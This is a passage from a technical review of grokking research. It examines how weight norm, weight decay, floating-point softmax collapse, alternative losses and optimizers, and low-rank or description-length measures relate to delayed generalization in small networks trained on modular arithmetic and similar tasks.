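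Briefly changing the norm had little effect on the time to generalize. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the free value, and then let training continue, that time stayed within about 15% of its usual value. Starting with smaller weights had no lasting effect either, since the norm soon drifted back. The norm affects the timing only if it stays high or low for much of the plateau. This fits with Ali (2026), who, according to Verma, found a critical window for applying weight decay in tasks that combine several steps but not in modular arithmetic.

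### Why the norm need not fall

Generalization at a constant norm seems at first to contradict the idea that weight decay drives grokking by shrinking the weights. In these runs, decay multiplies all the weights by the same factor and the rescaling immediately restores their size, so decay can hardly act in the usual way.

Circuit efficiency still predicts generalization when the norm is fixed, because the more efficient circuit produces larger logits from the same norm. In the earlier example with κ = 2, the memorizing circuit needs a squared norm of 4 for each unit of logit and the generalizing circuit needs 1. A squared norm of 36 therefore gives 9 units of logit and a training loss of 0.014 if the network only memorizes, and 36 units and a loss of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if it only generalizes. Gradient descent on the training loss alone therefore favours the generalizing circuit. Whenever it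 enlarges the weights that this circuit uses, the rescaling that keeps the norm fixed shrinks all the others, including those that only store memorized answers.

The example also suggests why a higher norm delays generalization. If the squared norm is reduced from 36 to 16, the norm shrinks by a third, and memorization gives only 4 units of logit and a loss of 1.12. Switching to the general rule would then lower the loss by about 1.1, compared with 0.014 at the larger norm, so the gradient towards the efficient circuit is correspondingly stronger. This can only be part of the explanation, because AdamW compensates for small gradients. Truong and colleagues leave the derivation of their exponential law to future work.

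On this reading, a falling norm speeds up grokking because it keeps the training loss sensitive to efficiency. The norm at which free networks generalize is then simply the value they have reached when the general rule becomes dominant. Consistent with this, it rises as decay weakens, from about 49 at λ = 3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. In some runs, the network generalizes even though the norm grows throughout.

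The data from Truong and colleagues do not fully support their claim that no amount of weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm networks. They argue that decay only lowers the norm, but the free runs in that comparison used decay strengths between 1 and 8. At λ = 0.3 they report a norm of 63, which matches the networks they held 15% above the free value, so weaker decay probably does reach that state.

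### Where the total norm stops mattering

The argument requires that larger weights produce larger logits. But many transformers include LayerNorm, which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size. Weights before it can then grow or shrink with little effect on the output, so their size is only weakly related to the function the network computes.

Truong and colleagues compared one-layer attention networks with and without LayerNorm. In the networks with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization varied considerably with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding that norm too high delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two, and doing the same to an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

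Without LayerNorm, the delay again grew exponentially with the norm, about twice as steeply as in the simpler network. The median time to generalize was 718 steps at 0.85 times the free norm, 6,608 at the free norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times it, and all 16 seeds generalized in each case. Raising the norm 15% above the free norm thus increased the median time about elevenfold, whereas changing the norm had little effect in a similar transformer with LayerNorm.

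The results also depend on the task. In sparse parity, the input is a string of bits, and the network has to discover which few are relevant and whether they contain an even or odd number of ones. Truong and colleagues found that a fourfold change in learning rate changed the norm at generalization by only about 3%, much as in modular addition. But the norm varied with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker decay. They suggest that sparse parity has many general solutions with different norms, whereas those for modular addition all have similar norms. In the delay-law experiments, which used a different sparse parity set-up, the final squared norm was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorization, and the 15 networks generalized with no delay.

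## Can grokking happen without weight decay?

Early experiments had conflicting results. Power and colleagues' division run and the networks in *When Data Falls Short* generalized without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues' networks needed decay or another regularizer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this conflict comes from rounding errors, which, without decay, often wipe out part of the gradient before the network learns the general rule.

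### How rounding stops learning

A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, which Prieto and colleagues call "naïve loss minimization". In a plain network, this amounts to lengthening the weight vector without changing its direction. The researchers compared this direction with the actual updates of networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that the two were closely aligned soon after the networks had fitted their training pairs. In the output layers, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) reached 0.9.

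The logits cannot grow forever, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits. Neighbouring numbers just above 1 are therefore 2⁻²³ apart, about 0.00000012, and adding much less than that to 1 changes nothing. (Computers round to the nearest number they can store, so the exact cutoff is half that gap.)

The softmax function performs this kind of addition on every training example. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, so the right answer adds exactly 1 to the total and each wrong answer adds a small number. The table shows what happens in addition modulo 113 if the right answer's logit exceeds each of the 112 wrong ones by the same amount.

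| Lead of the right logit | Sum over the wrong answers | Total stored in float32 | Computed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 1.0051 | 0.0051 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00000024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 22 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0 |

A network can reach a lead of 22 quite easily. If its lead is 5.5, it has to quadruple its logits, which requires increasing the norm by only 59% if it has three layers of weights.

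At that point the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1. The gradient on the right logit equals this probability minus 1, so it is exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients on the wrong logits stay nonzero because the software computes each of them without adding it to 1, so training still lowers the wrong logits but no longer raises the right one. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with a right logit of 9 and two wrong logits of −9. The gradient on the right logit should be about −3 × 10⁻⁸, which balances the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ on each wrong logit, but standard software returns zero.

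To test whether this loss of gradient is enough to stop generalization, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was generalizing and removed the gradient on its correct-class logits from epoch 6,000 onwards. Its test accuracy stopped improving, much as it does in networks that collapse without intervention.

They also trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and tracked the share of training examples that had collapsed. With large training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse began. Calculating the softmax in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, delayed the collapse and gave higher test accuracy, while float16 made it happen earlier. When trained on only 40% of the addition table, even the float64 networks collapsed before their test accuracy had improved.

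This dependence on dataset size may explain why the early results disagreed, since Power and colleagues trained on half of their table and Nanda and colleagues on 30%. Float32 alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Nanda and colleagues already used float64, as Barron and colleagues note. But float64 also has a limit, reached when the correct answer leads all the wrong answers combined by about 37, compared with 16.6 for float32.

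### Training without the collapse

If collapse is what stops these networks, preventing it should let them grok. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is 0 or more, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

This replacement, called StableMax, computes each answer's probability by dividing its value of s by the total, as the softmax does with exponentials. With a right logit of 11 and all 112 wrong ones at −11, the softmax loss in float32 is zero. With StableMax, the right answer contributes 12 to the total and the wrong ones together contribute 9.3. The right answer's probability is therefore only 0.56, and the loss is 0.58, which is large enough for the network to keep learning.

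Networks trained on 40% of the addition table without regularization memorized permanently with softmax, but grokked when StableMax replaced it. StableMax also produced grokking on sparse parity, and in both transformers and simpler networks. The norm rose substantially while the networks generalized, so grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. The conjecture in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* that networks generalize once their norm has dropped to 30–50% of its value at memorization can hold only for networks trained with weight decay.

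The output weights of a network that grokked with StableMax were again concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had suspected that weight decay produces this sparsity. Prieto and colleagues' evidence, which they describe as very superficial, suggests that training can produce a sparse solution without a cleanup phase driven by weight decay.

StableMax is a different loss function, so it might favour generalization for reasons unrelated to rounding. Barron and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the ordinary cross-entropy calculation so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With standard software, test accuracy climbed to 61%, then fell to 23% after training hit the float32 limit around step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, it reached 85%.

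The optimizer makes accuracy drop instead of levelling off. While the gradients are close to zero, Adam's running average of their squares shrinks. When the gradient on the correct class's logit returns, Adam divides it by this very small average and takes a very large step.

Rounding can also slow networks that do have weight decay. On addition modulo 31 with a decay strength of 1, average test accuracy was 100% with the corrected loss, 97% with StableMax and 94% with the standard loss. Under these conditions, decay stops the lead from growing beyond about log(1/ε), where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this is 18.4, slightly above the float32 limit, so decay at this setting doesn't fully protect a network from collapse.

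### Removing the growth itself

StableMax makes grokking possible but leaves the delay in place. To remove the delay, Prieto and colleagues changed the direction of each update. If w is the vector of all the weights and g is the gradient, their method, ⊥Grad, uses only

g⊥ = g − (w·g / w·w) w

This subtracts the part of the gradient that points along the weights. With weights (3, 4) and gradient (−2, −1), that part is (−1.2, −1.6), which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The remaining step is perpendicular to the weights, so it turns them and hardly changes their length.

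A transformer trained with ⊥Grad on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorizing the training data. On modular addition, the AdamW version of ⊥Grad generalized sooner than AdamW with the best weight decay setting. The networks with weight decay fitted their training pairs first and generalized later, while training and test accuracy rose almost together under ⊥Grad.

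This result is weaker evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation than it might seem, because a more efficient circuit lowers the loss even at a fixed norm, as in the rescaling experiments of Truong and colleagues. Prieto and colleagues explain the delay under weight decay similarly. They argue that updates in other directions take over only when scaling up the weights no longer lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

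Stopping the growth of the logits is not always enough for grokking. A squared-error loss rises when logits overshoot their targets, so training with it does not keep enlarging them. Networks with one hidden layer do grok with this loss and no regularization, but Prieto and colleagues found that deeper networks did not generalize in the same settings.

The delay also depends on how easy the training pairs are to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own symbol, networks generalized without regularization or a delay. This helps explain why softmax collapse is mainly a problem on tasks like these, where a network sees a small set of easily memorized examples thousands of times. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

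### Other penalties and growing norms

Other penalties can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They penalized either the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours setting many weights to zero, or the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices built from few independent patterns. Both penalties led to grokking. Weaker penalties and lower learning rates lengthened the delay before generalization, as with weight decay. With the penalty on absolute values, the Euclidean norm of the parameters rose even as the network generalized.

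The choice of penalty can matter even in a small model. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 2. The rule "copy the second number" has weights (0, 1). The weights (0.4, 0.8) fit the example equally well and have a smaller squared norm, 0.8 instead of 1, so weight decay would favor them, even though they give wrong answers on other inputs. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights would favor the copying rule, because its sum is 1 instead of 1.2.

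Notsawo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, other penalties produce the same two phases that Boursier and colleagues found for weak weight decay. The second phase, in which the network reduces the penalized quantity, takes time proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. As before, this phase improves test accuracy only if the general solution makes that particular penalty small.

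Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking in a transformer when they penalized the absolute values of its weights. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this penalty may be too weak to stop a transformer's large weights from growing. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, but scaling up the network's weights enlarges the large ones most.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) deliberately made the norm grow by subtracting 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm from the loss, which rewards larger weights. The experiment followed the *Omnigrok* set-up for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and unusually large starting weights. The network still generalized late, while its norm kept rising far beyond the "Goldilocks zone".

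Truong and colleagues describe Golechha's experiment as having no weight decay, but Golechha kept AdamW's decay at 0.01. The added reward probably outweighed it, because Adam amplifies very small gradients. With the usual ε, once other gradients have almost vanished, the reward enlarges each weight by up to 0.004% per step, while decay shrinks it by 0.001%. The result is therefore good evidence that the total norm need not fall for grokking to happen, but only for images. In Golechha's experiment on film reviews, the norm fell as usual.

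Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, argue that generalization depends on which connections a network uses. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. When retrained, this sparse network generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training pairs. A dense network with its starting weights scaled down to the same norm took much longer. Equally sparse networks chosen by other pruning methods did no better than the original dense one.

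This comparison rules out a small starting norm as the explanation for the sparse network's speed. But the sparse network's connections were chosen from a network that had already found the general rule, a head start that an ordinary newly initialized network lacks. The dense and sparse networks also ended up with similar norms, as expected if both had found an efficient solution.

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a memorizing network and trained it only by learning which weights to delete. They used no weight decay and left the remaining weights unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92% on average by epoch 2,000. Deleting weights also reduces the parameter norm, so this may be another way to remove memorization rather than an alternative to the explanation based on norm.

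### Lazy features and small steps

Two further explanations for the delay concern how fast a network changes its internal features. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a move from lazy to rich training. In the lazy phase, the network fits the data while its features barely change from their random initialization, so it behaves much like a linear model. In the rich phase, it slowly changes those features to suit the task.

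Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier. With a factor of 100, raising a logit by 1 takes a change of only 0.01 in the unscaled output, so small changes to the weights are enough. According to Prieto and colleagues, changing this factor can lengthen or shorten the delay before generalization in networks that generalize anyway. In deeper networks, or with cross-entropy and no regularization, they found no value that produced grokking.

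"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" proposes that softmax collapse traps some networks in the lazy phase. When the starting weights of a network trained on MNIST were multiplied by 100, the share of collapsed examples was near 100% from the start of training. It fell only when weight decay reduced the weight norm, and test accuracy then improved. If this is right, the lazy-to-rich account describes what changes during the delay before generalization, and collapse explains why some networks need weight decay to generalize.

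The other explanation concerns the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the weights it changes. In a scale-invariant network, where multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ for Adam and η/‖w‖² for plain gradient descent. If the norm triples, each Adam step changes the direction of the weights a third as much. Growing weights therefore slow feature learning, and weight decay can speed it up by shrinking them.

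*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests this on a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of a modular addition table. The method adds normalization layers and resets the norm of each weight matrix after every update, so the learning rate directly controls how far the weights turn. Raising the learning rate after it had fallen triggered grokking at any chosen point in training, and the learning rates that triggered it also made the internal features change faster. The increase must be temporary because the network needs small steps for its final adjustments.

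Something other than weight decay can start the transition here too. The effective learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the delay in networks without normalization layers, because Truong and colleagues found that a higher norm lengthened the delay in these networks far more than smaller relative steps could.

### Can efficiency explain a growing norm?

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent also favours the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. If so, grokking should become slower as weight decay weakens but still happen without it. They add that similar arguments may hold for other kinds of regularization, which would include the penalties used by Notsawo and colleagues.

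A theorem published by Lyu and Li in 2019 gives this idea some support. It concerns networks whose logits grow as a fixed power κ of their weights. For such a network, the normalized margin is

(smallest lead of a right answer over its closest rival) / ‖w‖^κ

According to Prieto and colleagues' summary of the theorem, gradient descent keeps increasing this ratio after the network has fitted every training example. The norm grows without limit, but the weights also turn towards directions that give a larger lead for the same norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

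Suppose again that κ is 2, and that the memorizing circuit uses a squared norm of 4 to produce one unit of logit, while the generalizing circuit uses 1. A network that only memorizes, with a squared norm of 36, has a lead of 9 on the training pairs, or 0.25 per unit of squared norm. Later its squared norm grows to 100, with 80 in the generalizing circuit and 20 in the memorizing one. Its lead is now 85, or 0.85 per unit. The network has become more than three times as efficient even though its norm has risen from 6 to 10.

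A rising total norm therefore doesn't refute the efficiency account, which compares circuits at the same logits.

The theorem only partly supports the account, however. It applies to gradient descent with exact arithmetic, but most of these experiments used Adam, and softmax collapse can stop learning before the weights have changed direction enough. The theorem also doesn't cover StableMax, because its loss shrinks much more slowly than cross-entropy as the logits grow. A more direct test would be to continue training a network that has generalized, without weight decay, on a subset of the data below the critical dataset size. If gradient descent favors efficient circuits as weight decay does, the network should slowly return to memorization.

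### When weight decay is not enough

Other experiments show that weight decay does not guarantee generalization. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes networks trained on 60% of the addition table modulo 31 for up to 15,000 epochs. With ordinary backpropagation and Adam, all 20 runs at four decay strengths between 0.0001 and 0.003 grokked, while none of the five runs without decay did. At a strength of 0.01, the networks could not fit their training pairs.

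But four other learning rules memorized the training pairs and did not generalize with any of the three seeds, even at a decay strength of 0.001, where backpropagation always succeeded. Two of them send errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights. The third keeps only the sign of each gradient, and the fourth adds a fixed random direction to every update.

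The paper's explanation resembles Musat's. Under ordinary backpropagation, nothing opposes weight decay in directions that don't affect the training outputs. If a learning rule adds a constant push b in such a direction, the useless weights there settle at a size of b/λ instead of shrinking to zero, however long training continues.

To test this, the study measured q, the norm of the weight vector's component in these directions. At epoch 300, all 27 networks in the main comparison had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy, but q was at most 22.0 in those that later generalized and at least 27.7 in those that never did. The total norm did not separate the two groups at that stage.

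The gap in q was not a reliable early warning sign, because no single threshold early in training predicted which networks would generalize. Backpropagation with a decay strength of 0.0001 always led to grokking, despite an average q of 31.3 at epoch 300. In variants of the fixed-direction rule, some networks with a q of 24.9 generalized, while others with a q of 18.6 did not. A low q at the end of training did accompany generalization in the main comparison.

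Whether decay helps also depends on the data, since ungrokking happens under weight decay and ordinary backpropagation when the training set is too small.

### How decay speeds up grokking

The claim that weight decay speeds up grokking has much stronger support. In Prieto and colleagues' tests, as in the sweeps described earlier, increasing weight decay shortened the delay until the decay was strong enough to interfere with learning. However, ⊥Grad produced grokking sooner than the best weight decay setting they tried.

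Prieto and colleagues attribute the benefit of weight decay mainly to limiting the growth of the logits and preventing rounding errors. Ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it when the training set falls below a certain size, suggests that decay also favours efficient circuits, as Varma and colleagues claim. Softmax collapse can stop a network from learning, but it does not obviously explain this loss.

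Barron and colleagues' corrected loss also helps separate the two effects, because it removes the rounding problem with or without weight decay. On a² + b² modulo 97, their networks reached 85% test accuracy without decay and 100% with a decay strength of 0.2. Adam's ε also differed between these runs, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it suggests that weight decay helps networks generalize even when the rounding problem is removed.

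## Is a small parameter norm the same as a compact algorithm?

Weight decay acts directly only on the size of a network's weights. Whether it also favours compact algorithms depends on how closely small weights are associated with two other properties: weight matrices with few independent directions, and a short description of the function the network computes. Discussions of grokking often treat all three properties as one.

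The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, which equals the number of its singular values above zero. Singular values are the amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers often use the effective rank instead. To calculate it, they divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting fractions and take the exponential of that entropy. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while one of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give about 1.2.

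The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, but any compressed description gives an upper bound.

A matrix can have a small norm, a low rank or a short description without having the other two. The 100 × 100 identity matrix, which copies its input, has rank 100, the maximum for its size, but takes only a few words to describe. The outer product of two lists of 100 random numbers has rank 1, but its description has to include all 200 numbers. Multiplying either matrix by 0.01 makes its norm 100 times smaller, leaves its rank unchanged and hardly affects its description.

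### A proof that links norm to program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a close link for one class of networks. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, ‖θ‖ the parameter norm, and δ the smallest non-zero size a weight can have. Then, as K grows,

smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The minimum covers all networks in the class that compute the function, whatever their size.

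The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly and adds a position to its context each time, so it can run any program. The second is that every weight is a whole multiple of δ, up to a fixed maximum.

Under the second assumption, each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to ‖θ‖²/δ², so a small norm means few non-zero weights. If a network has k non-zero weights, specifying the position of each takes about log₂ k bits, so the whole network can be written as a program of about k log₂ k bits. That program cannot be shorter than K. For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of about K/log₂ K non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it.

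The counting argument fails if weights can take any value. Suppose a model receives the same input x twice and predicts w₁x + w₂x. It can copy x with weights (1, 0), whose squared norm is 1, or with (0.5, 0.5), whose squared norm is 0.5. Weight decay favours the second pair, although it has more nonzero weights. If δ is 1, the second pair is not available. Computers also store weights with limited precision, but the steps are so fine that a network can nearly always halve a weight.

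The formula is also unreliable for small programs. For a program of about a million bits, it gives roughly 52,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in the proof, with the sizes Musat chose, uses about 387,000 just to store the program. Addition modulo 113 fits in one line of code, so the theorem barely constrains the networks in grokking experiments.

Musat notes that the result concerns the true minimum and does not cover training. No training method could always find that minimum, because its norm would then give a good estimate of K for long programs, and no algorithm can provide one. Random sampling doesn't find it either. Musat shows that very large looped networks with independent random weights either almost never have a small norm or almost never output anything.

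Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proved a looser result for residual networks, which have no loops and in which each layer adds its output to its input. The result relates these networks to circuits of logic gates. A simplified version of Jacot's measure multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight, then sums the results. Minimizing the full version guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so the circuit for a task that needs 1,000 gates might have a million. Jacot chose this measure partly to avoid the "pathologies" of the ordinary norm. The result therefore supports a link between circuit size and this measure, but not between circuit size and the ordinary norm, which weight decay reduces.

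### Why decay lowers the rank of a product

Weight decay has a more direct effect on compactness wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices together. Start with two single weights, a and b, and suppose the network only uses their product s = ab, which is positive. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative,

½(a² + b²) ≥ ab = s

with equality when a = b = √s. The cheapest way to produce s therefore costs s, whereas a single weight of size s would cost ½s².

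The same holds for matrices. Let W = ABᵀ have singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, with directions uᵢ on one side and vᵢ on the other. The columns of A can be √sᵢ·uᵢ and those of B √sᵢ·vᵢ. Each pair of columns then adds sᵢ to ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), and the total is the sum of the singular values. No other choice of A and B costs less, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

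Decay on A and B thus acts like a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of their product. This is the two-layer case of the formula that Wang and Jacot used for networks that only multiply matrices.

To see why this favours low rank, suppose the singular value s fits the data best, and training minimizes ½(s − t)² plus a penalty over t ≥ 0. If the penalty is λt, the best t is s − λ, or zero if s is smaller than λ. If the penalty is ½λt², as it is for a single matrix, the best t is s/(1 + λ), which is zero only when s is zero. For λ = 0.5, five singular values change as follows.

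| Value in the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Single matrix | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The product drops from rank 5 to rank 3, while the single matrix keeps its full rank.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, applied this result to transformers. An attention head uses the product of its query and key matrices to decide which positions to read from, and the product of two other matrices to write what it has read. They proved that the two penalties have matching local minima for any differentiable loss. In an idealized version of gradient descent with bounded weights, the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training ends.

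In a language model with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention matrices lowered the rank of both products but did not always improve the model. With a decay strength of 0.25 on the other main layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 11.63 with no decay on attention, 11.52 at a strength of 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the two penalties almost coincided in the published weights of LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

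### Does low rank produce the general rule?

Several studies have found that rank falls around the time a network groks, which could mean that low rank causes generalization. Mehendale and Chopra tested this on addition modulo 97 in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026). Their one-layer transformers fitted the training pairs within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of one of the main matrices dropped early because the initial weights decayed. Its steepest fall after that came about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. This later fall began earlier, but in 28 of 29 runs only after test accuracy had started to rise.

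They then limited the rank of this matrix from the start by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. The finished networks needed only about 13 directions, so a limit of 32 was well above what they used. Networks with this limit grokked at step 14,350 on average, compared with 14,100 for networks with the same kind of product but no limit. Tighter limits of 24 and 16 made grokking less reliable. Limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, but the pattern was erratic, since four of five runs grokked at rank 24 and only one did at rank 32.

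Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their experiment shows that low rank from the start does not help. But a network may need spare directions to find the rule even if it can do without them later, so a gradual reduction in rank during training could still help cause grokking.

A simpler network in the same study, with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, separates norm, rank and generalization more clearly. It generalized at about the same time with no weight decay as with a decay strength of 0.1. At the default strength, 0.01, its norm grew throughout training. At the end its weights were still spread over about 45 of the 48 possible frequencies, and deleting even a few of its 128 directions noticeably changed its outputs. Weight decay kept the network's effective rank higher. The rank fell by 15% without decay but by only 0.5% at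 a strength of 0.1, because decay held back the few directions that would otherwise have outgrown the rest.

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found a similar mismatch in networks held at fixed norms. In one simple architecture, networks with larger norms ended with lower-rank embeddings. In transformers, the norm did not predict the final rank. The embedding's rank also kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the simple networks had generalized, so much of the compression came too late to explain their test accuracy.

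### The same function at a different norm

The simplest argument against using the norm as a measure of complexity is that rescaling weights can change the norm without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4) and a normalization step divides this by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's weights were ten times smaller, it would output (0.3, 0.4), which the normalization step would divide by 0.5 to give (0.6, 0.8) again.

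Li (2026) explains in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* that if a matrix's length does not affect the loss, the loss gradient is always perpendicular to the matrix, while weight decay acts parallel to it. Weight decay can therefore change the matrix's length but cannot directly turn it towards a different function. It still affects training indirectly by changing the effective learning rate.

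Li's alternative, Low-Rank Decay, penalizes the nuclear norm. It subtracts the same amount from every singular value, whereas ordinary weight decay multiplies them all by the same factor. Under ordinary decay of 10%, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.1 become 2.7, 0.9 and 0.09, and their proportions stay the same. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 2.9, 0.9 and 0, which removes one direction.

Li compared Low-Rank Decay with ordinary weight decay on addition modulo 97, using a two-layer transformer that normalizes its queries and keys. With 40% of the addition table as training data, the network with Low-Rank Decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay stayed below 50%. A measure of the rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to 3 with Low-Rank Decay and stayed near 25 with ordinary decay.

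This comparison probably overstates the advantage. The strongest ordinary decay Li tried was 0.05, a twentieth of the usual grokking setting, and networks with such weak decay often take far more than 3,000 steps even without normalization. Li describes the work as a preliminary draft, reports no results over several seeds, and does not claim to have shown that low rank caused the generalization. In Mehendale and Chopra's simple network, a nuclear-norm penalty had the opposite effect, delaying grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

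Normalization also limits the result of Kobayashi and colleagues. Their proof requires the loss to depend on the two matrices only through their product. If a network normalizes queries and keys separately, the query and key matrices no longer meet this requirement, though the other pair may.

### Measuring compression directly

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that researchers should measure description length itself. On the project's web page, they compare a network whose weights all equal 10 with one whose weights all equal 1. The first has ten times the norm, but both are equally easy to describe.

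Limiting the size of weights does little to reduce the information they can hold. A weight that ranges up to λ in steps of δ can hold about log₂(λ/δ) bits. Making the range a thousand times smaller removes only about ten bits per weight, and the network can still store detail in the finer digits.

A trained network contains a lot of random detail left over from its initial weights, so compressing the weights directly gives almost the same file size throughout training. DeMoss and colleagues first remove as much of this detail as they can. They replace each matrix with a lower-rank approximation where this saves space, and round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid. They search automatically for the coarsest version whose training loss stays within a set tolerance of the original. They then compress that version with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and use the file size as an upper bound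 on the network's complexity.

They applied this to transformers trained on four operations modulo 113. The file size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized, and their file size usually stayed high.

The usual tolerance, a loss of 1, was generous. A network with that loss typically assigns the right answer a probability of only 37%, so the compressed version may perform much worse than the original. But the rise and fall in complexity also appeared at other tolerances. A bigger limitation is that rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. For those networks, the measured fall in complexity depends on the low-rank step, so it is not independent of the evidence about rank.

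The most compressible networks came not from weight decay alone but from combining it with random noise added to the weights and a penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Rescaling a matrix does not change this penalty. It would be useful to apply the compression measure to networks that grok without weight decay while their norm rises. If their file size also fell, that would show that compression does not require a shrinking norm.

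### Simplicity in other kinds of model

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, describe training as minimizing error plus a penalty on complexity, so their version of the theory doesn't refer to circuits or weight matrices. In their account, if complicated solutions with low error are easy to reach but simple ones are not, training finds a complicated solution first, and the penalty then slowly moves it towards a simpler one. They assume that the simpler solution generalizes better on the tasks they study, so test accuracy improves late.

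They found grokking in a linear model with two training examples. Its inputs were x, x², x³ and sin(100x), but only x mattered. They started the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three weights at 0.9. The model fitted both examples early but classified new ones well only after the penalty had reduced the other three weights. Without the penalty, it did not grok, and neither did their Gaussian process classifiers, which make predictions by comparing new inputs with the training inputs.

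"Complexity" means something different in each of these models. In the linear model, it is a sum of squared weights. In the Gaussian processes, it is a distance between probability distributions, and Miller and colleagues warn that its values at different points in training may not be comparable. The experiments show that a penalty can produce delayed generalization in different models, but what counts as a simple solution depends on the penalty. An ordinary squared-weight penalty can also be the wrong choice, as Notsawo and colleagues found when recovering sparse vectors and low-rank matrices.

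### Which kind of compactness weight decay favours

A compactness pressure is any tendency of training to produce a solution with a short description rather than one made of many separate special cases. The toy results are evidence of such a pressure when the alternatives are a rule and a list of stored answers. A longer list needs both a longer description and a larger norm, so with enough examples the rule has the shorter description and the smaller norm.

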